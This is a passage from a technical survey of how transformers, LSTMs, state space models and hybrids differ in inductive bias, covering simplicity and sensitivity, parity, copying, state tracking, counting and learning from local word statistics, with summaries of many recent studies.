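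They then tested whether weakening this preference hurt generalisation. They used networks with tanh units (a smooth S-shaped nonlinearity), which prefer simple functions less strongly when their initial weights are larger. With the spread of the initial weights eight times as large, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but this was too little to offset the huge number of complex functions. When the target was simple, these networks, trained on half of the 128 inputs, made far more mistakes on the other half than networks with the smaller spread. Both did badly on very complex targets. Knowing that an architecture prefers simple functions is therefore not enough, because even a preference that sounds enormous can be too weak to help.

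Bhattamishra and colleagues measured the sensitivity of transformers and LSTMs with random weights, mostly on 20-bit inputs. When they drew each weight uniformly between −10 and 10, most transformers computed functions of very low sensitivity. The LSTMs' sensitivities were much higher, though still below the 1/2 typical of a random function. Adding layers raised sensitivity in both, but 12-layer transformers were still well below one-layer LSTMs.

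Random LSTMs are much more likely than random transformers to compute parity on five bits. There are 2³² functions of five bits, and Bhattamishra and colleagues put the chance of picking parity from them at random at less than one in two billion. About one in 30,000 of 10 million small random LSTMs computed it, while none of 10 million random transformers did. Random LSTMs therefore have a marked tendency towards parity, which is short to describe but as sensitive as a function can be.

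The gap was smaller with the initial weights used in practice. Both architectures then had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was somewhat lower. Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest that the gap is large with large random weights because a head's scores are then so far apart that the softmax puts nearly all the attention on one position. Such transformers can compute only what a shallow circuit of AND and OR gates can, and these circuits have low average sensitivity. This explanation may not apply to networks that start from small weights, so I would not treat the large gap as a measurement of the bias in practical models.

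### Whether training follows the same preference

Mingard and colleagues found that training reaches functions about as often as random draws would, but they did not include transformers. Bhattamishra and colleagues used that result to predict that trained transformers would also favour low sensitivity, then tested the prediction by training on random labels.

One study trained transformers and LSTMs of similar size on datasets of 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels, until they made no errors on the training set. Because the labels follow no rule, a network's answers on other strings reflect its own bias. Sensitivity, which measures how often changing one bit of the input changes the output, rose during training in both architectures, so both learned simpler functions first. Earlier studies had found the same order in feed-forward networks. But the transformers finished with much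 lower sensitivity than the LSTMs.

The architecture with the lower sensitivity before training also had the lower sensitivity afterwards, as the argument from random weights predicts. This supports the argument only loosely, because the experiment did not compare how often training and random draws reached particular functions. Mingard and colleagues had made that comparison for simpler networks.

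### Parity over all the bits and parity over a few

Random labels follow no rule that a network could apply to new inputs, so they can't show which architecture generalises better. To test generalisation, Bhattamishra and colleagues used sparse functions, which depend on only a few of the input bits. For example, a sparse parity on 40 bits could output 1 if the number of ones among bits 3, 11, 20 and 36 is odd, and 0 otherwise. Its sensitivity is 4/40, or 0.1, because only four of the 40 possible single-bit flips change the output. The learner isn't told which four bits matter, and there are 91,390 possible sets of four.

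With 30,000 training strings, the two architectures had opposite strengths:

| Task on 40-bit strings | Sensitivity | Transformers | LSTMs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parity of all 40 bits | 1 | Struggled to fit the data or generalise | Generalised easily |
| Parity of 4 of the bits | 0.1 | Generalised well | Fitted the training data, but did little better than chance on new strings |

Transformers generalised better than LSTMs even when some training labels were wrong. When Bhattamishra and colleagues flipped between 5% and 20% of the training labels, transformers still reached perfect accuracy on clean test strings. With a tenth of the labels wrong, their training accuracy levelled off at about 90%, so they had learned the rule and not the errors. Some transformers began to memorise the errors after much longer training. LSTMs memorised all the training labels, including the wrong ones.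 Transformers also generalised perfectly on ten random functions that each depended on five of 50 input bits, with a tenth of the labels wrong, while LSTMs struggled to pass 75% accuracy.

Bhattamishra and colleagues reject a preference for low sensitivity as a direct explanation of why transformers learn sparse parities, though they say the two could be related. They also say it is unclear why LSTMs overfit. Transformers' advantage over LSTMs has limits. LSTMs learned sparse parities on strings of up to 20 bits. Transformers overfitted when they had only 1,000 training strings, and failed to generalise well on parities of five bits out of 100. The two architectures performed about equally on versions of the tasks with strings of varying length.

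Another explanation is that each architecture does well on functions that it can express cheaply. Someone reading a string from left to right can compute full parity by remembering one bit, whether the count so far is odd. For a sparse parity, the reader also has to know the current position, which takes roughly two states per position instead of two in all. Attention can pick out four positions directly. On this account, a sparse parity is simple for a transformer and full parity is simple for an LSTM, as people who think attention changes the bias would expect. (Parity is also a basic test of state tracking.)

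### Why sensitive functions are hard for transformers

Chiang and Cholak showed in 2022 that a transformer can represent parity for strings up to a fixed length, so its difficulty lies in learning the function. Parity may be hard to learn because a head outputs a weighted average over positions. If the head spreads its attention evenly over 40 bits, flipping one of them moves the average by only 1/40 of the difference between a one and a zero. To compute parity from that average, later layers must switch answers at every step of 1/40. This requires precise weights, and a small error in them gives the wrong answer on many strings.

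Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are sensitive functions hard for transformers?*, proved more generally that transformers whose output is sensitive to many parts of the input occupy isolated points in the space of weights, so moving a short distance away gives a different function. This fits both earlier findings, since random draws of weights will rarely land on an isolated point and gradient descent will have trouble finding one. It also gives attention a role in the preference for simple functions, whereas the argument that transformers share their bias with simpler networks does not. An LSTM doesn't average over positions as attention does, and it can track parity by flipping a stored bit each time it reads a one.

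### Which components produce the preference

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and co-authors looked for the source of the preference for simple functions in a network's components. They gave small MLPs random weights, computed their outputs over a grid of inputs, and measured how much high-frequency variation the outputs contained and how well they compressed. The measures largely agreed.

ReLU networks computed simple functions at every depth and with weights of any size. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, lowered the complexity of the functions for every nonlinearity tested. Layer normalisation stopped large weights from raising complexity. Networks that used tanh or sine nonlinearities, or that multiplied internal values together, computed far more complex functions as their depth or weights grew. Layer width made no difference, so a network can have more capacity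 without having a different bias.

These differences carried over to trained networks. ReLU networks could fit the training data for every version of a classification task based on sums modulo a number, but they generalised only on the lowest-frequency version. Networks with some other nonlinearities generalised on all the versions once the team tuned the scale of their inputs. The team also built a network with no bias towards any frequency. With random weights, it computed functions that looked like white noise, and it was practically useless after training.

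A standard transformer contains residual connections, layer normalisation and GeLU, which behaves much like ReLU, so it should share the preference of simpler networks for simple functions. In a test of this, untrained copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, generated 100-token sequences that were fairly compressible. Replacing GeLU with ReLU made the sequences simpler, and replacing it with tanh or sine made them more complex, as in MLPs. This is good evidence that transformers and MLPs share part of their bias because they have components in common.

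*Neural Redshift* counts attention among the parts that raise complexity, because a head multiplies internal values together, whereas Hahn and Rofin's result suggests that attention makes sensitive functions harder to learn. The two claims concern different aspects of a head. The MLP experiments tested multiplication within a single vector, not averaging over many positions. A head does both, and the net effect may depend on the task.

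### From strings of bits to text

Most of this evidence comes from short strings of bits, and it is unclear how much of it applies to text. The GPT-2 test used tokens, but a very sensitive function can produce a compressible sequence. Suppose each new bit is the parity of the previous three. Starting from 100, this produces 100110011001..., which repeats every four bits, even though changing any one of the previous three bits changes the next bit. An untrained model that repeats itself might therefore be computing either a simple function of its context or a sensitive one.

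Bhattamishra and colleagues also tested the models on two collections of film reviews. They replaced one word at a time with random words and measured how much a trained model's judgement of the review changed. As with bits, transformers and LSTMs both became more sensitive during training, so both again learned simple functions first. But this time the transformers did not end up less sensitive than the LSTMs. Film reviews may be a weak test, since a few words often determine whether a review is positive or negative, and both architectures can find them.

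Language models also select between simple and complex patterns while processing a prompt, with their weights fixed. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) studied this with Markov chains, random sequences in which each symbol depends only on the few before it. The next symbol depends on the last symbol in an order-1 chain and on the last three in an order-3 chain. A model that sees an order-1 sequence could use either an order-1 or an order-3 table of next-symbol probabilities, because an order-3 table can list the same probabilities regardless of the two earlier symbols.

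They trained small transformers on a mixture of new order-1 and order-3 chains. On an unseen order-1 chain, the transformers' predictions matched the counts of what had followed the last symbol, and on an order-3 chain they matched the counts for the last three. Deora and colleagues explain this with an approximate formula for how well order s accounts for a sequence X of T symbols from a vocabulary of V:

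$$\log p(X \mid s) \approx \text{fit}_s(X) - \frac{V^s(V-1)}{2}\log T$$

The first term is the log-probability that the best order-s table gives the sequence, and the second is a penalty for the number of entries in that table. With three symbols and a sequence of length 300, the penalty is about 17 for order 1 and 154 for order 3, so the order-3 table is preferred only if it makes the sequence about 10⁵⁹ times as probable as the order-1 table does. If an order-3 chain generated the sequence, this eventually happens as the length T increases, because the improvement in fit grows in proportion to T and the penalty only with log T.

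Much of this apparent preference for simplicity comes from the training data. When Deora and colleagues trained transformers on order-3 chains alone, the models did not switch to order-1 counts on order-1 sequences. Models trained on the mixture showed no clear preference on order-2 chains, which they had never seen. So the transformers had learned to choose between the types of chain in their training data, and did not always use the simplest explanation. Any architecture that learned to predict the mixture optimally would make the same choice.

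LSTMs needed considerably more capacity than transformers before they consistently chose the right order. Deora and colleagues call this a weaker preference for simplicity, though it could equally mean that LSTMs find it harder to keep the counts. The researchers also gave GPT-4 lists of short bit strings whose labels fitted both "copy the first bit" and "take the majority of three bits". On a new string where the two rules disagreed, GPT-4 tended to copy the first bit. This is consistent with the results on small models, but GPT-4's training text could explain it as well as its architecture could.

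### When the preference leads to the wrong function

A preference for simple functions that helps transformers ignore wrong labels can lead them to learn the wrong function when the errors are in the inputs. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers and LSTMs on strings with randomly flipped bits, but kept each original string's label. They then tested the models on strings without errors to see whether they had learned the original function.

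The function that best predicts labels from corrupted strings may, however, be simpler than the true one. Suppose the true answer is "yes" only when three particular bits are all ones, and each bit has a 25% chance of being flipped. When all three bits read as ones, the chance that all three were originally ones is 0.75³, or about 42%. The best guess is "no" even then, so a learner that minimises its errors on the corrupted data should always answer "no". That constant answer has a sensitivity of zero, compared with 1/4 for the true function on those three bits.

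Parity and the majority of an odd number of bits are exceptions, because each is also the best predictor of its own output from corrupted inputs. On such majorities, the median transformer did better than the best of 300 LSTMs, even at modest error rates. Transformers also learned the parity of four bits out of 20 more often than LSTMs. But on random functions of five to eight bits, transformers usually failed to learn the original function, although they predicted the corrupted data almost as well as possible. Sparse parities and majorities are common test cases, so they may have made transformers look more robust than they are.

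Training rewards the best predictor of the corrupted data, which is enough to explain most of those failures without a preference for simplicity. Peters and colleagues therefore built a case in which the true function and a much less sensitive one predict the corrupted data about equally well. The transformers still moved towards the less sensitive function, while LSTMs memorised the training data and learned neither. The transformers could learn the true function when the training objective also rewarded sensitivity, but only if the reward was within a narrow range. This experiment is the clearest evidence here that the preference for simplicity affects what trained transformers learn. Peters and colleagues caution that the effect needs fairly high error rates, which natural data may not have.

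### How well the preference suits different tasks

If nonlinearities control much of the preference for simple functions, researchers can learn new ones for a task and check whether the standard choice was already close to the best. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this for MLPs, letting the nonlinearity take almost any shape and adjusting it to improve accuracy on held-out data. For image classification, starting from ReLU led to a curve very close to GeLU and brought little improvement. When the same networks had to output a digit's value as a number, new and more irregular curves did clearly better, and networks using them computed more complex functions.

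Similarly, plain MLPs generally did worse than decision trees on 16 tabular datasets, and learned nonlinearities closed the gap. A small change in one column of a table, such as the day of the week, can change the right answer abruptly, which is rare for small changes to an image.

In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) later applied a similar method to transformers. They learned nonlinearities for one dataset, froze them, and used them in new transformers trained from scratch on that dataset and on others. On addition and nested modular arithmetic, the new transformers learned two to three times as fast as standard ones. On some tasks, standard transformers succeeded or failed depending on their random starting weights, and the learned nonlinearities removed most of that variation. But the gains rarely transferred to other algorithmic tasks, except between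 closely related ones such as addition and addition with the digits reversed. Many of the new transformers did worse than standard ones on tasks that their nonlinearities were not learned for.

Tuning the nonlinearities produced much smaller gains on language, but those gains transferred much better. On simple children's stories, it changed next-token prediction accuracy by between −0.1 and +2.4 percentage points, depending on model size. Nonlinearities tuned on one collection of text or code worked about as well on the others. Replacing the softmax in the attention heads at best matched the standard design.

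These results fit the view that bias is not a single quantity. The standard transformer's preferences suit language fairly well and arithmetic poorly, and a small change to one component can reverse that. The results are weaker evidence about how transformers compare with LSTMs, because Teney and colleagues did not tune the LSTMs in the same way. The models were also tiny by current standards, and the team accepts that differences between architectures may vanish with more data.

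## Recall and state tracking: what attention and recurrence each make easy to learn

A transformer keeps every past token available, while a recurrent network applies one update rule to a state of fixed size. This should make recall easier for transformers to learn, and state tracking (keeping a running record that each new input changes) easier for recurrent networks. Experiments mostly support this, but many state space models have the same trouble with state tracking as transformers, and transformers have much less trouble when they write down their intermediate results.

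### Copying and the size of the state

The simplest test of recall is to read a string and then repeat it. If each of 1,000 tokens can be any of 50,000, specifying the string takes 1,000 × log₂ 50,000, or about 15,600 bits. A recurrent network has to produce the copy from the state it has reached at the end of the string. Each state leads to only one copy, so the network can copy at most as many different strings as it has possible states. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, turn this into a bound. On random strings of L tokens from a vocabulary of D, a model with |S| possible states has an error rate of

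$$\text{err} > 1 - \frac{|S|}{D^L}$$

A state that is ten bits too small therefore copies fewer than one string in a thousand correctly.

In practice the state may well be large enough. A state of 1,000 32-bit numbers holds 32,000 bits, in principle enough for about 2,000 such tokens. The bound rules out copying only for longer texts, and it doesn't establish whether a network learns to use this capacity during training.

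Jelassi and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can copy very long random strings. Their construction combines each run of n tokens into a compact code, finds where the most recent run occurred earlier, and outputs the token that followed it there. It can fail only if the string contains the same run twice. For a random string of L tokens drawn from an alphabet of size D, the probability of this is below L²/Dⁿ. With 300 random letters and runs of five, that is under 0.8%. The vectors' length needs to grow only in proportion to n, so modestly wider vectors allow much longer strings. The transformer still has to store the whole string in its keys and values.

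### Copying in trained models

These proofs concern what a network could do with the right weights. To see what training produces, Jelassi and colleagues trained a transformer and a Mamba model with about 160 million weights each, and the largest LSTM they could train, with 40 million. To learn to copy random strings of up to 300 letters, the transformer needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-state model. The LSTM did not learn to copy strings that long, though it could copy shorter ones.

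The team also trained models on strings of up to 50 letters until all of them were perfect, then tested them on strings of up to 1,000. Mamba and the LSTM failed almost as soon as the strings got longer than 50. Transformers got worse much more gradually. How much worse depended on how they encoded position, and one that used the position encoding from the proof stayed almost perfect up to 1,000 letters. That transformer also seemed to have learned the procedure from the proof. Its accuracy held up when the team planted repeated runs of four or fewer letters in the strings but fell when the runs had five or more, as we would expect if it matched on the last five letters.

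Recall is easier for a fixed-state model when the query comes before the text to be searched. In another task, models had to output the letters that followed a given run of letters in a string. When the run came after the string, transformers trained on strings of up to 30 letters did fairly well on strings of 100, and the fixed-state models did poorly. When the run came first, the fixed-state models generalised perfectly to longer strings and beat some of the transformers. They could check for the run as they processed the string, so they had little to store.

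Jelassi and colleagues found the same gap in language models trained on ordinary text. They compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text, at sizes up to 2.8 billion weights. The Mamba models were slightly better at predicting that text. But even the smallest transformer, with 410 million weights, was far better than the largest Mamba at repeating a passage, and better at finding a number in a phone book of 70 or more entries. The two largest models did about equally well at answering questions about short paragraphs, but Mamba got worse as the paragraphs got longer.

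The largest Mamba models had enough bits in their states to hold these passages, so capacity alone doesn't explain the gap. The architecture makes copying hard to learn even for passages much shorter than the length at which copying becomes impossible. Limited memory probably still contributes, since shuffling the words of a passage, which makes it harder to compress, hurt Mamba more than the transformers.

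### What a fixed number of attention layers can compute

Parity is a simple state-tracking task that LSTMs learn easily. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved an early limit on how well transformers can do it. The limit applies to a single pass through a network that has the same number of layers and heads however long the input is.

Hahn's strictest result assumes hard attention, in which each head reads only the position with the highest score. For any such transformer, fixing a small, well-chosen fraction of the input bits can draw the heads' attention to those bits, so that the output depends on only a bounded number of the others, however long the input is. Parity depends on every bit, so the transformer must get some long strings wrong. The same proof covers checking whether brackets match.

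The result is weaker for real transformers, which use soft attention and so spread weight over many positions. Changing one symbol in an input of length n changes the final vector by at most a constant times 1/n, where the constant depends on the weights. If the rest of the network is smooth, its predictions for strings with an odd number of ones and strings with an even number must become nearly the same as the strings get longer. This limits the confidence of the predictions but not their accuracy. Hahn noted that a comparable limit on accuracy would settle a long-standing open problem in complexity theory.

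In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022), Chiang and Cholak set the weights of a two-layer transformer by hand so that it computes parity for strings of any length. Attention in the first layer computes k/n, the fraction of the n bits that are ones. The second layer uses position vectors that alternate in sign to test whether position k is odd or even. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) gives a different construction that uses three layers.

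We can't infer from this what a transformer will learn. Weights that solve a task may exist but be so isolated that training rarely finds them, as Hahn and Rofin's later work suggests. And a limit that holds only as strings grow without bound doesn't prevent a network from learning the task at every length it will meet in practice. To compare inductive biases, we need to know how much data or how many layers each architecture needs to learn the task.

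### Why many state space models have the same difficulty

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved that the state space models S4 and Mamba cannot in general track state as well as an LSTM does, even though they are also recurrent. Their main example is a sequence of instructions for rearranging five balls, such as "swap balls 1 and 3, swap balls 3 and 5", followed by a question about where a ball ended up. Tracking a chess game from a list of source and target squares is at least as hard, because a suitable series of moves can rearrange five pieces in any way.

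"The Illusion of State in State-Space Models" showed that a fixed number of S4 or Mamba layers can compute only what a fixed-depth circuit can, where each gate tests whether enough of its inputs are on. Earlier work had proved the same limit for transformers. If a widely believed but unproven assumption in complexity theory holds, no such circuit can track rearrangements of five objects over sequences of every length.

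The reason is the matrix that carries the old state forward. S4 multiplies the state by the same matrix at every step, so the effect of many steps is a power of that matrix, which a shallow circuit can compute. Mamba's matrix depends on the input but is diagonal, so it scales each stored number separately. Scaling by 2 and then by 3 has the same effect as scaling by 3 and then by 2. Order does matter for rearrangements, because swapping the first two balls and then the last two gives a different result from doing the swaps the other way round.

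A dense matrix (one whose entries can all be nonzero) solves this problem if it depends on the input. Suppose the state has five entries, with a 1 at the place of the ball we are following and 0s elsewhere. The matrix for "swap places 1 and 3" exchanges the first and third entries, so multiplying the state by the matrix for each instruction in turn moves the 1 to the right place. One layer is enough, and the model can still train largely in parallel.

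Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal measured the fewest layers each architecture needed to exceed 90% accuracy at each sequence length. One-layer recurrent networks and one-layer models with dense, input-dependent matrices learned the rearrangement task at every length tested. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as sequences got longer. Transformers never needed fewer layers than the other two and often needed more. The same happened on an easier task that shallow circuits can compute but in which order still matters. Either these architectures have no fixed-depth solution to that task, or training fails to find one.

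*The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026) describes a proof that Mamba, with finite precision, can't even compute parity for inputs of every length. Mamba multiplies stored numbers by factors between 0 and 1, so it can keep a value or erase it, but it can't reverse its sign. Allowing factors down to −1 removes this limitation. A more recent version, Mamba-3, uses complex numbers, which can rotate a stored value. Rotating by a fifth of a turn for each unit added is a natural way to add modulo 5.

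But rotations in a plane also give the same result in any order, and *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) reports that standard Mamba-3 still makes errors on rearrangements of five objects. A single block could track them once reflections that depend on the input were added. A reflection can swap two stored numbers, since reflecting the point (x, y) in the line x = y gives (y, x). State tracking therefore depends on the kind of state update, not simply on whether the model is a transformer or a recurrent network.

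### How much data state tracking takes

Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured how many examples each architecture needs to learn a task. The main task was adding a sequence of numbers modulo m, for nine values of m from 2 (parity) to 100 and maximum lengths from 5 to 30. They repeated part of the study with rearrangements of five objects. They tested models on new sequences of the same lengths as those in training, whereas most earlier studies had used longer ones. A model could therefore succeed without finding a rule that also works on longer sequences.

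The experiments used three forms of supervision. For the input 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 and modulus 5, the running totals are 2, 3, 3, 1 and 0. A model trained on outcomes alone reads the numbers and learns to output only the final 0. With chain of thought, it reads all the numbers and then writes the totals in order. With aligned supervision, it outputs each total as soon as it reads the corresponding number.

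For each combination of task, supervision and architecture, the team searched for the smallest sufficient training set. A size was sufficient if at least one of 15 runs (five random seeds at each of three learning rates) brought the error on held-out examples below a strict threshold. No run used more than 16 million examples. The study took over 200,000 training runs. The transformer had six layers and the LSTM had one, but their stated dimensions imply about 4.7 million weights each, excluding embeddings.

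The two architectures need quite different supervision. These are the smallest sufficient training sets at modulus 5, with lengths drawn evenly from 2 to 20:

| Supervision | Transformer | LSTM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final answer only | Not learned | Not learned |
| Chain of thought | About 1,700 | About 68,000 |
| Aligned | About 2 million | 80 |

The transformer needed nearly 1,200 times as many examples with aligned supervision as with chain of thought, even though both formats supply the same running totals. The LSTM needed about 850 times as many with chain of thought as with aligned supervision. With aligned supervision, a state space model with dense matrices needed even fewer examples than the LSTM, only ten. Ten sequences with an average length of 11 contain about 110 steps, and addition modulo 5 has only 25 cases to learn, so a model that applies one rule at every step doesn't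 need many sequences.

Neither architecture in the table learned this setting from final answers alone. On parity with lengths up to 20, however, the LSTM needed 64 examples, while the transformer did not learn the task. The dense state space model learned modulus 5 from final answers at lengths up to 30, using about 1,100 examples.

With aligned supervision at modulus 5, the transformer needed about 9,200 examples when every sequence had 20 numbers, but 2 million when lengths varied. Much of its difficulty therefore comes from having to handle many lengths at once.

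### Why writing out the steps helps transformers

A six-layer transformer can't do 20 additions in a row in one pass. It has to learn a shortcut that combines many inputs in parallel, which is harder than learning the single step that an LSTM repeats.

With chain of thought, the model only has to look up the total it has just written and one input number, then add them. This turns a long state-tracking problem into a series of short look-ups, which attention does well. Hahn's limit still holds for each pass, but each pass has little to compute. With aligned supervision, the model also outputs each total, but its next input is another number from the original sequence, so it has to work out every total from the numbers themselves.

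The same format is hard for a recurrent network because it adds a recall problem. The LSTM reads the whole input before it writes the first total, so it has to remember every number to work through them again. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that this memory bottleneck is why the LSTM needs so many more examples.

Language models can avoid much of the transformer's weakness by writing out their reasoning, as long as they have learned which steps to write. The results with final answers alone suggest that discovering those steps inside a single pass would be hard. However, these results come from small networks on artificial tasks, and Ebrahimi and colleagues leave open how the data requirements carry over to running code or operating a computer.

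### Whether one rule serves every length

A model with a reusable step should get better at long sequences by practising on short ones. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested this by comparing one model trained on all lengths with separate models for each length. Writing N*ₙ for the number of examples that a model needs for length n alone, and N*_joint for the number it needs for all lengths together, they define the sharing factor as

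$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_{n=2}^{L} N^*_n}{N^*_{\text{joint}}}$$

A factor well above 1 means that examples of one length help the model learn the others. If the model learns each length separately, the factor is about 1.

For transformers with chain of thought at modulus 5, the factor was 0.28. They needed 33 examples for sequences of five numbers and 30 for sequences of ten. Nine separate models for lengths 2 to 10 would need roughly 300 examples in total, while a single model for all nine lengths needed about 1,100. The LSTM with aligned supervision needed 95 examples for length 5 and 70 for length 10, but a single model for all lengths up to 10 needed only 107. Mamba shared slightly more across lengths than transformers in most formats, but far less than the LSTM. The pattern was the same for rearrangements of five objects.

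Ebrahimi and colleagues interpret factors far below 1 as a sign that solutions for different lengths compete for the network's capacity. For chain of thought, there may be a simpler explanation. If every sequence has ten numbers, each total is the same distance from the number the model needs to look up. When lengths vary, that distance varies too, and the model has to learn a more general look-up. Training on all lengths would then be harder than any of the separate tasks even if the solutions didn't compete. Under either explanation, the transformer did not get the benefit that a recurrent network gets from repeating one step.

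When training included every sequence of one length before adding longer ones, an LSTM with aligned supervision learned parity for lengths up to 20 from seven examples, none longer than three bits. The transformer needed about a million examples, roughly the number of all sequences of 19 bits or fewer. A high sharing factor also correlated with success on sequences twice as long as any in training. On these longer sequences, LSTMs with aligned supervision had perfect accuracy at modulus 5, while transformers stayed close to chance under every form of supervision.

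### Counting past the training range

Counting also tests whether a model has learned a repeatable step. In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, Chang and Bisk (2024) trained models on up to 50 items and tested them on 51 to 100. The models output the count at every item, similar to aligned supervision. On the simplest version of the task, transformers with no position information scored 2% on counts of up to 50, the same as a model that always gives the same one of the 50 answers, and 0% on larger counts. They fail because attention takes an average, and the average of identical items doesn't depend on how many there are.

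Testing larger counts fairly is hard, because a model that has never output "51" in training won't output it in a test. Adding the sequence from 1 to 100 to the training data didn't help, since models could learn the order of the numbers without connecting them to quantities. Chang and Bisk therefore also started some counts at a later number, such as 20, so that the model learned to output every number up to 100 but never saw more than 50 items.

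Transformers with one or two layers struggled to count beyond the training range. Some with four layers succeeded, but different kinds of counting needed different ways of encoding position. Older recurrent networks, including LSTMs, succeeded on every version of the task. An earlier study, *What they do when in doubt* (2020), found that LSTM-based models could learn to count from a single training example. Mamba and other newer recurrent designs did worse than the LSTMs. Chang and Bisk attribute this to the changes that let the newer designs train in parallel.

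These scores are the best of five random seeds at the best point in training, so they show what each architecture can learn under favourable conditions. Even then, the transformers' scores depend on position encoding, which is a problem for any general claim about transformers. Jelassi and colleagues saw a similar dependence in copying, where the right encoding extended success from 50 letters to 1,000.

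### Combining attention and recurrence

If attention is good at recall and recurrence is good at state tracking, a model with both kinds of layer should be better at recall than a purely recurrent model and better at state tracking than a transformer. Developers have built large hybrids, including Nemotron-H, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5. But in most comparisons between hybrids and transformers, the models also differ in training data or methods.

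Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, made a closer comparison at 7 billion weights. They started from the design of Olmo 3, a transformer in which three quarters of the layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. They replaced those layers with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design, and left full attention in the remaining quarter. With S for the state, k and v for the key and value, and α and β for gates between 0 and 1, each recurrent head computes

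$$S_t = \alpha_t\, S_{t-1}\left(I - 2\beta_t\, k_t k_t^\top\right) + v_t k_t^\top$$

The last term stores a new value under its key, as linear attention does. Before that, the bracket changes the value already stored under that key. It erases the old value when β is one half and reverses its sign when β is close to 1, which makes the bracket nearly a reflection. These layers can therefore do the kind of state tracking that Mamba's diagonal matrices can't. Each also stores about a fifteenth as many numbers as the window layer it replaced.

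Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. On RULER, which tests finding and using information in long texts, it scored 76.9 to Olmo 3's 70.9 at 64,000 tokens when both models used the same context-extension method, but 92.8 to 95.8 at 4,000 tokens. It was also worse on code at the end of the main training stage, though it caught up after further training.

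The comparison shows that recurrent layers complement full attention better than short attention windows do, at least in this design. It doesn't show that recurrence makes attention unnecessary, because both models have full attention in a quarter of their layers. It's less clear that state tracking explains the gains, since MMLU has little to do with parity or rearranging balls. Merrill, Li and colleagues acknowledge this and offer a theory of why being able to express more functions could make learning efficient even on unrelated tasks.

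Merrill, Li and colleagues proved that a hybrid of attention and Gated DeltaNet can solve some problems related to running code that neither can solve alone, and they found that such hybrids can learn these problems. Part of their proof relies on an unproven conjecture and doesn't allow the models to write out intermediate steps. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) proves without such a conjecture that hybrids can solve some problems that transformers can't, for models that store numbers with fixed precision. This holds even if the transformer can write intermediate steps, as long as their number grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

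## What different architectures learn from the same text, and how the gap changes with scale

Researchers use tasks such as copying and parity because they reveal differences between architectures that ordinary text may not. Most words in a newspaper depend on grammar, topic and the few words before them, which transformers and recurrent networks can both use. So two architectures could perform very differently on parity and still learn much the same thing from English.

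In experiments on language, transformers and recurrent networks both rely heavily on nearby words and pick up patterns in a similar order. Differences in how they learn grammar are harder to establish, partly because many of the studies trained only one architecture. The clearest difference is that a classic LSTM needs more computation than a transformer to predict text equally well, and the ratio grows as the models get better.

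### Predicting from nearby words

Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, asked whether a language is harder to learn when nearby symbols say little about the next one. Their measure, m-local entropy, is the average uncertainty about the next symbol for a reader who sees only the m − 1 symbols before it:

$$H_m = -\sum_{c} P(c) \sum_{y} p(y \mid c)\,\log p(y \mid c)$$

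Here c runs over all strings of m − 1 symbols, P(c) is how often c occurs, and p(y | c) is the chance that y comes next.

Suppose a language is an endless string of pairs, each of which is "ab" or "cd" with equal chance. The first letter of a pair determines the second, so the letter after an a or a c has zero entropy. After a b or a d, a new pair begins, and the next letter has one bit of entropy because it is equally likely to be a or c. Each case occurs half the time, so the 2-local entropy is 0.5 bits.

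Swapping the middle two letters in each block of four turns "abcd" into "acbd". A reader who remembers everything can predict the string as well as before, because two letters in every four still follow from the other two, and the average uncertainty is still 0.5 bits per letter. But for a reader who sees only the previous letter, all four letters are now equally likely after an a, so the 2-local entropy has risen to 2 bits.

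Someya and colleagues took about 200,000 English sentences and reversed them, moved the even-numbered words ahead of the odd-numbered ones, or shuffled the words by a fixed scheme, either within short windows or across the whole sentence. Every change was reversible and kept the sentence's length, so a perfect learner could predict all 124 versions equally well. The 4-local entropy was 2.92 for the original and 2.98 for reversed English. Shuffling raised it to 3.68 within windows of three words, 4.03 within windows of seven, and 4.60 across whole sentences.

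They then trained a one-layer LSTM and a four-layer transformer on each version. For both models, the 4-local entropy accounted for about 92% of the variation in error between versions. This is striking because the two architectures mix information between positions in very different ways.

Shuffled English is an odd language, so the team repeated the test with 225 random automata, simple machines that have at most a few dozen states and emit a symbol each time they move from one state to the next. Again, both architectures did worse when local entropy was higher. But among automata of the same size, the transformers' predictions were consistently further from the true probabilities than the LSTMs'. Predicting an automaton's output requires tracking its state, so this result fits recurrent networks' advantage at state tracking.

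I am cautious about calling the common trend a shared inductive bias in any deep sense. When nearby symbols are uninformative, a learner has to search through combinations of distant ones, of which there are far more. That would be harder for almost any method that learns from limited data. The result is also a correlation, as Someya and colleagues point out, and the shuffles change more than local entropy. In the whole-sentence version, for instance, the shuffle depends on the sentence's length, which isn't available to a left-to-right model until the end of the sentence.

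### From short contexts to longer ones

Neural networks rely on nearby words most heavily at the start of training. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), Nora Belrose, Quintin Pope and others tested this on copies of the Pythia transformers saved throughout training. They generated text from n-gram models and measured how well each copy predicted it. Text from a two-word model reads plausibly from one word to the next but makes no sense as a whole. A network that has learned only two-word statistics should predict this text very well, while one that has learned to predict coherent text should do worse.

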